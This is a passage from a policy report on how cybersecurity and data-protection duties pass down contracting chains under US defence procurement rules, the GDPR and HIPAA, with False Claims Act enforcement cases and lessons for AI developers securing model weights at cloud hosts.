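The programme office that needs the work chooses the level for the prime contract. A subcontractor's level depends on the information it will handle. If Birch receives only federal contract information, it needs Level 1, whatever level Alder needs. If Alder's contract requires Level 3 and Birch receives controlled information, Birch normally needs at least Level 2 with an outside assessment.

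Alder can't look up Birch's result. Department officials can see it, but a prime contractor has to ask the supplier for a copy, and the FAQ describes this sharing as voluntary. Alder can still refuse to hire a supplier that won't share its result.

The department planned to introduce outside assessment gradually. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 was due on 10 November 2026 and would have generally required certificates from outside assessors for contracts involving controlled information.

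### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended the move to Phase 2 and ordered a 60-day review. The department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, which carry out the decision, also now limit programme offices to asking for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2. The offices can't require an outside certificate or a Level 3 assessment, even where they could have done so during Phase 1.

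Officials must also remove such requirements from open invitations to bid, and from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change. This changes only the prime contract, so Birch still owes any outside assessment written into its subcontract until Alder agrees to remove it. The procedures are addressed to officials, so a cautious prime can keep asking its suppliers for certificates.

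Davies's reasons were cost and speed. Ramish and Prince (2026) quote the memorandum's description of CMMC as "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly, in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that outside certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. Assessors were also in short supply. In May, Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were around 100, while experts thought the programme needed thousands.

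The shortage alone might have justified a delay. The cost argument is less straightforward, because the department doesn't count the cost of meeting NIST SP 800-171 as a cost of CMMC. The older clause already requires contractors to meet that standard. If a company faces a huge bill because its security has large gaps, it has probably been breaking its contracts for some time.

The department described independent verification as necessary when it adopted the final purchasing rule in 2025, but a year later it called for alternatives to "prohibitive" outside assessment, as the law firm McDermott notes. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

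The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said over half supported the pause. This is good evidence that the programme was unpopular with the companies paying for it, but much weaker evidence about whether self-assessment keeps drawings safe.

On 3 September a class deviation turned the suspension from a policy into a binding purchasing rule and required contracting officers to remove all outside-assessment requirements. That will make the decision harder to reverse, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). The review was due to end on 11 September. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, but outside assessment, the part that distinguished CMMC from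 the old system, remains suspended. Self-assessments and yearly affirmations continue, so Defense One's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (2026) overstated the change when it concluded in July that the department had "essentially ended" CMMC.

The security duties have not changed. Contractors must still meet NIST SP 800-171, report incidents and pass the clause on to their subcontractors. The government will carry out selected assessments itself, and a company that overstates its score in a self-assessment risks a fraud claim.

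Alder can usually assess itself if it keeps the Navy's drawings on a server in its own office, but if it moves them to an unauthorised cloud service, an outside assessor must find that service fully compliant. The suspension applied to CMMC but not to the cloud rule.

### Other valuable assets on rented machines

An AI developer that stores model weights with a host is in much the same position as Alder with its drawings. The DFARS clause wouldn't normally cover a commercial model's weights, because it applies only to information that the government already requires people to control. But a developer, or a customer contracting with one, could copy the clause's design. The developer would promise to put the weights only on machines that meet a named standard, to get the host's agreement to report break-ins and preserve evidence, and to take responsibility for the result.

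This avoids the argument about whether a host is a subcontractor. It also spares the developer from negotiating every security measure, as long as a suitable standard exists and hosts have a reason to meet it. The Pentagon's contractors form a large enough market for Microsoft to build special services for them, but few private customers could expect the same.

FedRAMP Moderate is probably not the right standard for protecting a leading model's weights. Foreign intelligence services might want them very badly, and the department itself reserves additional requirements for defending against such attackers. Encryption would help protect stored copies, but a host's machines ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

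The largest gap concerns the host's own staff and contractors. Alder must ensure that Cedar complies with paragraphs (c) to (g), but that list leaves out paragraph (m), which requires the clause to be copied into subcontracts. The cloud rule therefore doesn't require Cedar to pass the clause to the companies that maintain its machines. FedRAMP's controls cover staff screening and outside personnel, but they don't necessarily keep foreign staff away from the data. *DFARS 7012 FedRAMP Equivalency*, a slide deck from the National Defense Industrial Association, lists a commercial cloud service with a High authorisation but no restriction on foreign access. Microsoft's "digital escort" arrangement, which let engineers in China help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, showed that this is a practical concern.

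Making the customer responsible also doesn't ensure that it can pay. If Cedar loses the drawings, Alder is responsible to the Navy, but Cedar's standard terms determine how much Alder can recover from Cedar, and they may well cap Cedar's liability at a fraction of the loss. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have the same difficulty, and compensation would not recover the stolen copies.

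## How do data-protection duties pass from one processor to the next?

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires a company that handles personal data for someone else to work under a contract containing certain duties, and to put the same duties into its contract with any company it brings in to help. The Pentagon's cloud rule, by contrast, doesn't require a host to bind the companies that maintain its machines.

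The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is a company that the processor hires in turn. The legal definition of a processor also covers sub-processors at every level of the chain, so the duties that the GDPR places directly on processors apply to them too.

Suppose a hospital in Vienna uses patient-records software from Alder. Alder runs the software on machines rented from Cedar, a cloud host in Ireland. Cedar hires a support contractor, Dogwood, whose engineers can see patient records when they log in to fix faults. Dogwood is in a non-EU country whose data-protection law the European Commission has not recognised as adequate. The hospital is the controller, Alder is its processor, and Cedar and Dogwood are sub-processors.

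### The hospital's contract with Alder

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the hospital may choose only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" that their technical and organisational measures will meet the GDPR's requirements and protect people's rights. These guarantees are closer to evidence that the processor can do what the law requires than to a promise to answer for someone else's failure.

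The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), a processor's guarantees count only if it can demonstrate them to the controller's satisfaction. The hospital might send Alder a questionnaire, read its security policies and audit reports, or inspect its premises. An approved certification can be part of the evidence. The hospital must check again at suitable intervals, because the duty lasts as long as the processing.

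The contract must then describe the processing, including its purpose, its duration and the kinds of data involved, and impose eight duties on Alder. Alder may use the records only on the hospital's documented instructions. It must make sure its staff keep them confidential, and take the security measures the GDPR requires. It must help the hospital respond to patients who exercise their rights, for example by asking to see their records. It must also help the hospital with security, breach reports and risk assessments. When the service ends, it must delete or return the records, whichever the hospital chooses. It must give the hospital the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits. Finally, it must follow Article 28's rules on hiring sub-processors.

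Alder may depart from the hospital's instructions if EU or national law requires it to. Ruth Boardman of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says almost all suppliers' standard agreements widen this exception to any applicable law. For a host with an American parent, that could include an order from a US court. The Board accepted that the wider wording does not in itself breach the GDPR, but said it does not release the processor from its GDPR duties. A host that obeys such an order may therefore comply with its contract but still breach the GDPR.

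If Alder starts using the records for its own purposes, such as developing a product to sell to insurers, it counts as a controller for that use under Article 28 and takes on a controller's heavier responsibilities.

### Hiring Cedar

Alder needs the hospital's written authorisation, either specific or general, before it hires Cedar. With a specific authorisation, the hospital approves a named company for a particular task. If it doesn't answer Alder's request within the agreed time, the EDPB treats the request as refused. With a general authorisation, the hospital accepts an initial list of sub-processors, and Alder must tell it about any planned change early enough for it to object. If the hospital doesn't respond, the change can go ahead.

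General authorisation suits a supplier with thousands of customers, but it leaves each customer with a rather weak right to object. Article 28 doesn't say what happens after an objection. If Alder refuses to drop the new company, the hospital may have to find other software and move all its records.

Alder must then impose "the same data protection obligations" on Cedar by contract. The Board reads this as requiring the same substance, so the wording can differ, as it can under FAR clauses that require only their substance to be passed down. Cedar must do the same with Dogwood. Article 28 places this duty directly on processors and also requires the hospital's contract to include it, so if Alder fails to pass the obligations on, it breaches both the law and its contract.

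The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) supplies ready-made clauses for controllers and processors, so hospitals and software firms don't have to draft all this themselves. The clauses also add detail to these duties. Alder must give the hospital a copy of its contract with Cedar on request, though it may remove business secrets, and must tell the hospital if Cedar breaks that contract. Alder must also get Cedar to agree that, if Alder disappears or becomes insolvent, the hospital can end Cedar's contract and order Cedar to erase or return the records.

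That last term eases the insolvency problem that the health ministry faced in the first example. The hospital could recover its data, but nobody else would have to pay any compensation due under Alder's contract.

If Cedar fails to meet its obligations, Alder remains "fully liable" to the hospital, even if Alder did nothing wrong. Article 28 doesn't say whether Alder may cap that liability in its contract, and suppliers often try to.

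### How much the hospital must know about Dogwood

In 2022 regulators jointly reviewed public bodies' use of cloud services, but the extent of some of these duties remained unclear. In July 2024 Denmark's regulator asked the EDPB whether a controller must identify every company in the chain or only the first line of sub-processors, and how closely it must check them.

That October, the EDPB answered that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, regardless of risk. The hospital should therefore have Dogwood's name, address and contact person, and a description of what Dogwood does with the records. Alder should provide these details without waiting for a request, and keep them up to date.

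The Board acknowledged that Article 28 doesn't state this, and inferred it from other GDPR requirements. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are generally entitled, if they ask, to the names of those who received their data. Controllers must also normally tell recipients when they correct or delete someone's data, and they may have to react quickly to a breach several companies down the chain. The Board added a practical reason: the hospital needs to be able to contact Dogwood if Cedar becomes insolvent or stops answering.

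The duty to check sub-processors' guarantees also applies whatever the risk, but the amount of checking varies with it. Health records are sensitive, so the hospital should examine the information it receives about each company more closely than it would for a newsletter mailing list. It can start with what Alder tells it, but should ask for more or check for itself if Alder's answers look incomplete or wrong.

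The Board was more lenient about contracts, and the hospital doesn't have to collect every sub-processing contract routinely. It should ask for one when it has a reason, such as a breach at Cedar, a published template that lacks required terms, or a request from a regulator. It should also have a process for checking a sample.

Despite this leniency, the Board observes in the same Opinion that a controller may need to read the contract to judge a sub-processor's guarantees, and the hospital must be able to prove afterwards that it checked enough. Even a complete file of contracts would not be sufficient, because, as the Board notes, clauses cannot by themselves show that anyone has put the guarantees into practice.

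The GDPR doesn't forbid foreign support staff, but if Dogwood's engineers open the records from abroad, that access can count as an international transfer even though the records stay on a machine in Ireland. Cedar, as the exporter, then has to prepare a map of which data goes where and why, identify the legal basis for the transfer, and assess whether local law would stop Dogwood from keeping its promises. The hospital must be able to show these documents to its regulator and should question them if they seem doubtful, so it can't easily remain unaware of the foreign staff.

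### The objection that long chains make this unworkable

HSF Kramer's *All the way down, as the EDPB highlights its high expectations* quotes the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, which called the end-to-end requirement "unrealistic" for cloud providers and their customers. The group argued that the requirement would overburden businesses, especially small ones, without really improving data protection. Freshfields' *EDPB Opinion* (2025) describes the Board's position as arguably stricter than common market practice, in which controllers often identify only the first line of sub-processors.

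In the IAPP article, Boardman objects that companies could disclose this much only through online portals that generate the information automatically. She expects the task to be difficult for every controller and probably out of reach for smaller firms, which often rely on online software with long chains of processors behind it. She also doubts that the people whose data is involved would find the details useful.

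There is also a legal objection. The GDPR gave processors duties of their own, and some readers took this to mean that the controller no longer had to answer for the whole chain. HSF Kramer notes that the Opinion may strike those readers as contrary to the GDPR's design.

The Board reasons that deciding who receives the data is one of the essential choices a controller makes. A hospital that has never heard of Dogwood can hardly have decided to let it see patients' records. The Board also holds that outsourcing should not leave people with less protection than if the controller did the work itself. It considered the practical difficulties controllers had raised and concluded that these don't excuse them.

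The Board has the better argument on identity. Cedar needed authorisation to hire Dogwood, so Dogwood's name should already have been passed up the chain. It is reasonable to ask software companies to build a portal that displays such names.

The objection to verification is harder to answer, because a small clinic has little hope of judging the security of a global cloud host. Boardman expects controllers to rely heavily on their main supplier's own checks. The clinic may end up with reassuring documents that nobody there can assess. The machine shops that had to review Microsoft's security evidence for the Pentagon were in the same position.

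The Opinion guides regulators and doesn't bind companies directly. Freshfields expects national regulators to take it into account when they enforce the rules. The Opinion doesn't bind the UK's regulator, which applies a near-identical Article 28.

### Clause 3 and the rights of patients

Within the EU, the GDPR lets a patient claim compensation, without a contract, from a controller or processor that harmed her by breaking its rules. But the GDPR may not apply to Dogwood, so Cedar needs a contract that gives her some of the same protection. The usual choice is a second set of standard clauses, written for transfers abroad, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021).

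Clause 3 of that set, "Third-party beneficiaries", lets the people whose data is involved enforce most of the clauses against either company. If Cedar and Dogwood sign them, a patient who has signed nothing could sue Dogwood for ignoring the hospital's instructions or neglecting security. She couldn't enforce terms that concern only the companies' dealings with each other, such as their audit rights.

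If Dogwood hires another company to do some of its work, Clause 9(b) requires it to impose in substance the same duties on that company, including the rights that patients have under Clause 3, so the right to sue passes down with the duties. Patients can also enforce Clause 9(b) itself, which lets them take action if Dogwood fails to pass the duties on.

Suppose one of Dogwood's engineers copies the records and sells them. Under Clause 12, a harmed patient can claim compensation from Dogwood, or from Cedar, which is liable for damage that Dogwood causes by breaching her rights. If both are responsible, she can sue either one for the whole amount and leave them to divide the cost. The hospital's own claim is still against Alder.

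Under Clause 13(b), Dogwood agrees to answer the European regulator's enquiries, submit to its audits and comply with its measures, including orders to pay compensation. The contract therefore gives the regulator a power over a foreign company that the GDPR alone might not provide.

Clause 3 expressly lets outsiders enforce the terms, which the subcontract in the New York restaurant case did not do. The contract must also be governed by the law of an EU country that recognises third-party rights, so the parties can't undo Clause 3 through their choice of law.

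A patient would still have to find out that Dogwood exists, although she can ask for a free copy of the clauses. EU courts can hear her case, but collecting money from a company with no assets in Europe may be slow or impossible, so she is usually better off suing Cedar. The clauses are also unavailable where the GDPR already applies to the importer's processing. The Commission's other set of clauses, for controllers and processors generally, has no equivalent of Clause 3 for individuals, who must rely on the GDPR itself.

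### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament must agree on the text. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in May that they had provisionally agreed on the part about the AI Act, but that the GDPR part remained much more contested.

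The 21 May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) would leave the duties in Article 28 unchanged but add one for processors. They would have to build data protection into the design and default settings of their services, a duty that currently falls on controllers. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also highlights this addition. The change makes sense for cloud services, since the hospital can't redesign Cedar's product.

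Two other parts of the draft could weaken oversight of the chain. Controllers would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to create a high risk for people. Regulators would therefore hear about fewer failures among sub-processors, though a leak of patient records would usually still have to be reported. Under the draft, whether data identifies someone would also depend on the actual capabilities of the controller or processor concerned. A host that stored records without names and could not link them to patients might argue that it held no personal data and owed none of these duties. The draft leaves much of that question to a future opinion from the EDPB.

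### Business associates in US health care

If the hospital were in Ohio, the main law would be the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Under HIPAA, Alder would be a "business associate", a company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information for a hospital. Since the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised its rules in 2013, the term has also covered subcontractors at every tier that handle the information, so Cedar and Dogwood would be business associates too.

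The hospital signs a business associate agreement with Alder, Alder signs one with Cedar, and Cedar signs one with Dogwood. HHS regulations set the minimum contents of each agreement. It must state how the company receiving the information may use it. It must also require that company to apply safeguards, report breaches and unauthorised uses, obtain the same restrictions from its own subcontractors, and return or destroy the information when the work ends, if feasible. No agreement can allow a use that the one above it forbids.

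HHS can also take action directly against Cedar if Cedar fails to secure the records, uses them in a way the rules don't allow, hides a breach from Alder or neglects to sign an agreement with Dogwood. Cedar is a business associate because of what it does with the records, even if Alder forgot to give it an agreement. Under HHS guidance on cloud computing, a host that stores only encrypted records and doesn't have the key is also a business associate.

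HIPAA requires less of the hospital than the GDPR does. The hospital needn't approve Cedar or know that Dogwood exists. It needn't monitor Alder either, although it must act if it learns of a serious pattern of violations. Patients can complain to HHS, and a state's attorney general can sue on behalf of residents, but courts have consistently held that HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so any suit they bring themselves must rest on state law.

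In January 2025 HHS proposed stricter checks. At least once a year, each business associate would have to confirm in writing that it had the required technical safeguards, and support this with an analysis by a qualified person. It would also have to get the same confirmation from its subcontractors. This resembles the EDPB's demand for verification, but it gives most of the work to the company being checked, which knows its own systems. That is probably more realistic for a small clinic than doing the checks itself, provided that the qualified person is willing to report problems.

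### Why a statute reaches further than a purchasing rule

| | US procurement | GDPR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the customer approve lower-tier companies? | Only for some first-tier subcontracts | Yes, at every tier | No |
| Must the customer know every company in the chain? | No | Yes, according to the EDPB | No |
| What does a lower-tier company owe if its contract omits the terms? | Usually nothing | Its statutory duties | Its statutory duties |
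| Which public body can act against it directly? | An agency, mainly through debarment | A data-protection regulator | HHS or a state attorney general |
| Can affected people enforce the contract? | Rarely | Yes, where Clause 3 applies | Not under HIPAA |

A missing clause does less damage in data protection than in procurement, because Cedar would still have to protect the records under the GDPR or HIPAA even if Alder left the terms out of its contract. Cedar would avoid only the duties specific to the hospital's contract, such as an instruction to keep the records in Austria.

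A data-protection regulator can also act against Cedar directly. It can investigate Cedar, order it to stop processing the records or fine it, whether or not Alder cooperates.

But these powers depend on the information's legal category. The GDPR and HIPAA don't generally require a host to protect an AI developer's model weights or follow the developer's safety framework. A developer could borrow the contractual parts by insisting on approving the host's subcontractors, keeping a list of every company with access to the weights, and giving outsiders a right like the one in Clause 3. It couldn't create a regulator, but a host could agree by contract to answer to a public body, as Dogwood does under Clause 13(b). That works only if a suitable body exists and is willing to take on the job.

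## How are flow-downs policed, and what do the checks catch?

Copying a duty into every contract in a chain achieves little unless somebody notices when a company breaks it. In recent US defence cases, the person who noticed has usually worked for the company at fault.

### Six ways a breach comes to light

Suppose Birch, which holds some of the Navy's engine drawings for Alder, never turned on two-step login for the server that stores them.

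Birch must assess its own security, and one of its officials may have to sign an attestation every year. These checks would catch the fault only if the official is careful and honest. Otherwise the official would sign anyway, and the false attestation would hide the fault at first, though it can later help prove that Birch misled its customer.

Alder could audit Birch, but the DFARS clause doesn't give Alder a right to inspect its suppliers' systems, so it would have to negotiate one. Even then, Alder may not look very hard, because finding the fault could delay its own delivery to the Navy.

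An outside assessor ought to catch the fault, though Birch would normally choose and pay the assessor. Birch doesn't pay government inspectors, but there are too few of them to visit every supplier. Birch's computer staff already know about the login, and one of them could become a whistleblower. If nobody acts, attackers may eventually get in, and the investigation will probably show how, but only after they have taken the drawings.

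### How the False Claims Act reaches a supplier

An employee who reports Birch can earn a share of what the government recovers under the False Claims Act. Under the U.S. Code (2010), anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, or causes someone else to submit one, is liable for three times the government's loss plus a civil penalty.

A claim can be false even when the goods are sound. If Alder bills the Navy knowing that it hasn't taken the security measures its contract requires, the government can argue that the invoice misrepresented what the Navy was paying for. "Knowingly" also covers reckless disregard for the truth, as Chopra (2026) explains in *CMMC Affirmation Trap*. An official who signs the yearly attestation without checking it therefore puts the company at risk.

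The law also applies to companies that never bill the government. Birch sends its invoices to Alder, and Alder may honestly believe Birch's systems are secure. But if Birch knows they aren't, the government can argue that Birch caused Alder to submit a false claim. The government can sue Birch without a contract between them, because a statute gives it the right. The flow-down clause still matters because it is the simplest evidence that Birch had the duty and knew about it.

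Suppose a court decides that the Navy lost $100,000 because it paid for protected work and got unprotected work. Birch would owe three times that amount, $300,000, plus penalties. The court could reduce the $300,000 to $200,000 if Birch had promptly admitted the violation and cooperated.

A whistleblower sues on the government's behalf. The court keeps the suit secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. Whistleblowers generally receive 15–30% of the recovery, according to Redstone GCI's *Whistleblowers Continue to File Qui Tam Suits for Cybersecurity Noncompliance*. The top of that range is for cases the government declines to join.

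Contractors have two serious defences. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a misrepresentation must be material to the government's decision to pay, so a contractor can argue that officials knew about its security gaps and paid anyway. It can also argue that the government lost nothing, because the parts worked and nobody stole any data. Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin'* (2024) suggests that the difficulty of showing a loss may explain why Penn State's settlement didn't mention restitution, the part of a payment that compensates the government for its loss. But Honeywell Aerospace's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with the Justice Department included $972,628 in restitution, even though the government had not alleged a data breach.

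### Settlements since October 2024

The Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud in October 2021. FCW's *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case* (2022) covered an early result, a $9 million settlement with the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne. Aerojet had told the government about hacking attempts but, according to the whistleblower, had not said that the systems under attack fell short of the minimum standards.

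The table lists nine later settlements over the security of defence contractors and their suppliers.

| Company and date | Payment | Main allegations | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State, October 2024 | $1.25 million | Missing controls and an unsuitable cloud host | Former chief information officer of its laboratory |
| MORSE, March 2025 | $4.6 million | Unsuitable email host, missing controls, inflated score | Head of security |
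| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | $8.4 million | No security plan for an internal development system | Former director of engineering |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, July 2025 | $1.75 million | Missing controls, information shared with a foreign software firm | The companies' own disclosure |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September 2025 | $875,000 | No antivirus tools in a laboratory, false score | Current or former employees |
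| Swiss Automation, December 2025 | $421,234 | Poorly protected drawings of parts | Former quality-control manager |
| LOGZONE, June 2026 | $507,144 | Missing controls | Government assessment |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2.04 million | Missing controls on internal networks | Former employee |
| ILC, November 2026 | $13 million | Unsafe cloud storage, missing security plans | Former director of cybersecurity |

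Seven of the nine cases began with an insider. None began with a prime contractor's audit or with an attack.

These figures don't measure how well each check works. If Alder found Birch's fault and got it fixed, there would be no lawsuit and few people would hear about it. The law also pays insiders to sue, so they are bound to bring many of the lawsuits. Across all subjects, the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports 1,297 whistleblower suits that year and 401 investigations opened by the government. Still, employees evidently saw a good deal that customers and inspectors had missed, sometimes for years.

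Five of the nine cases involved a cloud host or work below the top tier. Three involved a host and three involved lower-tier work, with Penn State's case counted in both.

#### Cloud hosts

MORSE, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, is the clearest example, because it admitted the facts. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, it used an outside company to host its email from January 2018 to September 2022 without ensuring that the host met the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate or would follow the Pentagon's rules on reporting incidents and preserving evidence. Both failures breached the "require and ensure" duty, which MORSE's own contracts spelled out.

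The allegations against Penn State covered 15 contracts or subcontracts with the Pentagon and NASA. For some of them, the university allegedly used a cloud provider that didn't meet the Pentagon's requirements, according to the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. The university had told the government that some controls were missing, but allegedly gave false dates for when it would put them in place.

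ILC's case is the largest of the nine. The company allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud provider without proper safeguards, as Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*. Its contracts were with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA.

In all three cases the customer, not the host, paid the settlement. The Pentagon's cloud rule should work the same way, but a host comes under pressure only if customers leave or claim the money back.

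#### Lower tiers

Swiss Automation machines metal parts in Illinois and sells them to defence contractors. According to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*, the government alleged that the company knew the security rules applied to suppliers as well as prime contractors, and that it had "caused the submission of false claims" by protecting drawings inadequately. The same theory would apply to Birch. The claims concerned nine purchase orders, which the *Settlement Agreement* lists by number.

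Chopra describes the case as the first settlement aimed at the defence supply chain, which is fair if that means the first with a company that was purely a supplier. But Penn State had settled a year earlier, and most of its 15 agreements were subcontracts, according to Crowell & Moring. According to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, Raytheon's noncompliant system had also supported 29 contracts and subcontracts.

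The same theory applies outside cybersecurity. The Justice Department's *Teledyne Electronic Safety Products Agrees to Pay $1.5M* describes a Navy subcontractor that settled allegations that it caused false claims by supplying aircraft parts that didn't meet specifications. Inspecting a part on arrival can catch a defect, but it can't show whether the part's drawings were badly protected, which may be why it took an employee to reveal the problem at Swiss Automation.

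#### What the companies paid

Most settlements come to about double the government's loss. A&O Shearman's *Defense Contractors To Pay $8.4 Million To Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2025) reports that $4.2 million of Raytheon and Nightwing's settlement was restitution, so they paid exactly double. LOGZONE also paid double, and Honeywell Aerospace paid 2.1 times its restitution. Swiss Automation, which made the smallest payment of the nine, paid about 2.9 times, close to the legal maximum.

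Companies that own up to violations pay less to settle. In *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*, the Justice Department gives Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant Capital Partners, credit for cooperating. They reportedly settled for about 1.5 times damages, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*.

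Even paying double can be severe for a small company. LOGZONE had received approximately $682,000 under its two Navy contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026), and it gave back about three-quarters of that. The sums are modest for a large company. The government recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025, less than 1% of everything it recovered under the Act.

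The whistleblowers received between 15% and 20% of the payment in the six cases where the Justice Department or the press gave a figure. ILC's former cybersecurity director, Philip Root, got $2.35 million. Jaime Gomez, who had managed quality control at Swiss Automation, got $65,291. Whistleblowing can end a career, and Gomez's settlement left him free to pursue a claim that the company had retaliated against him. An employee of a small supplier may therefore take a similar risk for a much smaller reward.

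Liability can also continue after a business changes owners. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, told reporters that it had inherited the problem and fixed it by October. Nightwing helped pay for conduct that allegedly ended about three years before it acquired Raytheon's business.

### Self-assessments and private assessments

Defence contractors score their own compliance with NIST SP 800-171 on a scale from −203 to 110. A perfect score means that all 110 controls are in place, and each missing control lowers the score according to its importance.

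LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021 (DefenseScoop, 2026), but the Pentagon's assessors gave it −170 in 2024. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* alleges that some of the missing controls could have led to significant exploitation of the system or theft of sensitive information. According to Shumaker, Georgia Tech's research arm reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that didn't correspond to any system it used for its contracts.

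MORSE claimed a score of 104 in January 2021. Its head of security, who later sued as a whistleblower, said he had found violations within weeks of arriving and warned senior executives several times. The company hired an outside consultant, who scored it at −142 in July 2022. The consultant's report showed that 78% of the controls were unmet, according to the whistleblower's complaint, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025). MORSE left the old score in the Pentagon's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

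So the outside assessment worked, but the result stayed inside the company that had paid for it. Crowell & Moring observes that no express rule required MORSE to update its score after an outside assessment. The firm also advises contractors to consider commissioning such assessments under attorney-client privilege, which would make the findings harder to use against them. That advice is sensible for a client, but it means an assessment protects customers further up the chain only if the contract requires the supplier to share the result.

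The government is most likely to pursue companies with huge gaps, so these cases are extreme and can't show how accurate a typical self-assessment is. But they do show that a score can be wrong by nearly the full scale for more than two years without anyone outside the company correcting it.

The Pentagon's decision in July 2026 to suspend outside assessment therefore means that catching false scores depends more on employees. If companies assess themselves, their employees and the government's few assessors are best placed to contradict a false score.

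### The wait between a report and a remedy

Whistleblower cases are slow. Rachel Tenney sued Honeywell in March 2022, and the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) announced the settlement in September 2026. The alleged failures continued until December 2023, 21 months after she sued.

Swiss Automation's case followed the same pattern. Gomez sued in August 2022, but one of the purchase orders in the settlement dates from October 2023. Because these suits begin in secret, a company may carry on without knowing that anyone has reported it.

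This delay matters less for punishing fraud and deterring other companies than for keeping information from thieves. For that purpose, a check that takes years to get a fault corrected is a poor substitute for one that finds the fault before the company receives the information.

### What government auditors found

*Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* (2019), by the Pentagon's inspector general, found that contractors didn't consistently apply the required controls, including basic ones such as multi-factor login and strong passwords. It also found that the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and didn't reliably track which contractors held controlled information.

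An office that can't list the prime contractors holding its information probably can't list the suppliers below them either. The inspector general's findings concern companies that contract directly with the department, which has some leverage over them. Supervision is unlikely to be better two tiers further down, where the department has no contract or leverage.

Outside assessors need supervision too. In January 2025 the inspector general reported that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorising the firms that would perform CMMC assessments. Customers have less reason to trust a certificate if nobody has properly checked the assessor who issued it, though the finding doesn't show that any particular assessor was incompetent.

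The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found similar weaknesses in the oversight of a very different kind of obligation. Large contractors often have to promise a share of their subcontracts to small businesses and report on their progress. In *Small Business Subcontracting* (2020), the GAO reviewed 26 contracts at four agencies and found that officials did not always make sure contractors filed the required reports, although this is one of the easiest things to check.

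### Microsoft's digital escorts

Journalism brought one of the most serious recent failures to light. In July 2025, ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, by Renee Dudley, reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems.

The Pentagon restricts who can access its sensitive data, so the engineers didn't log in themselves. They told a "digital escort" in the United States with a security clearance what to do, and the escort entered the commands. But many escorts knew much less about software than the engineers they were supervising, so they might be unable to tell a harmless repair from a command that gave spies access.

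Microsoft argued it had disclosed the escort arrangement to the government when it sought approval for its services. ProPublica later reported that a security plan the company gave the Pentagon in 2025 described escorted access without mentioning China. Within days of the first article, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit.

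The reporting did not establish that anybody had stolen data, and it is unclear whether Microsoft broke a clause, since cleared Americans did enter every command. This makes the case troubling for anyone who relies on formal checks. The service had passed government review, and an auditor who asked whether only authorised people had access could truthfully have answered yes. It would have been more useful to ask whether those people understood what they were typing.

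An AI developer could easily miss the same problem at its own host. A contract that limits access to approved staff would still let an approved technician copy commands written by somebody else. The developer would need to ask who writes the commands and have a right to that information for both the host's employees and its contractors.

### Fines on data processors

Data-protection regulators can fine a processor for poor security without proving a false claim or waiting for an insider.

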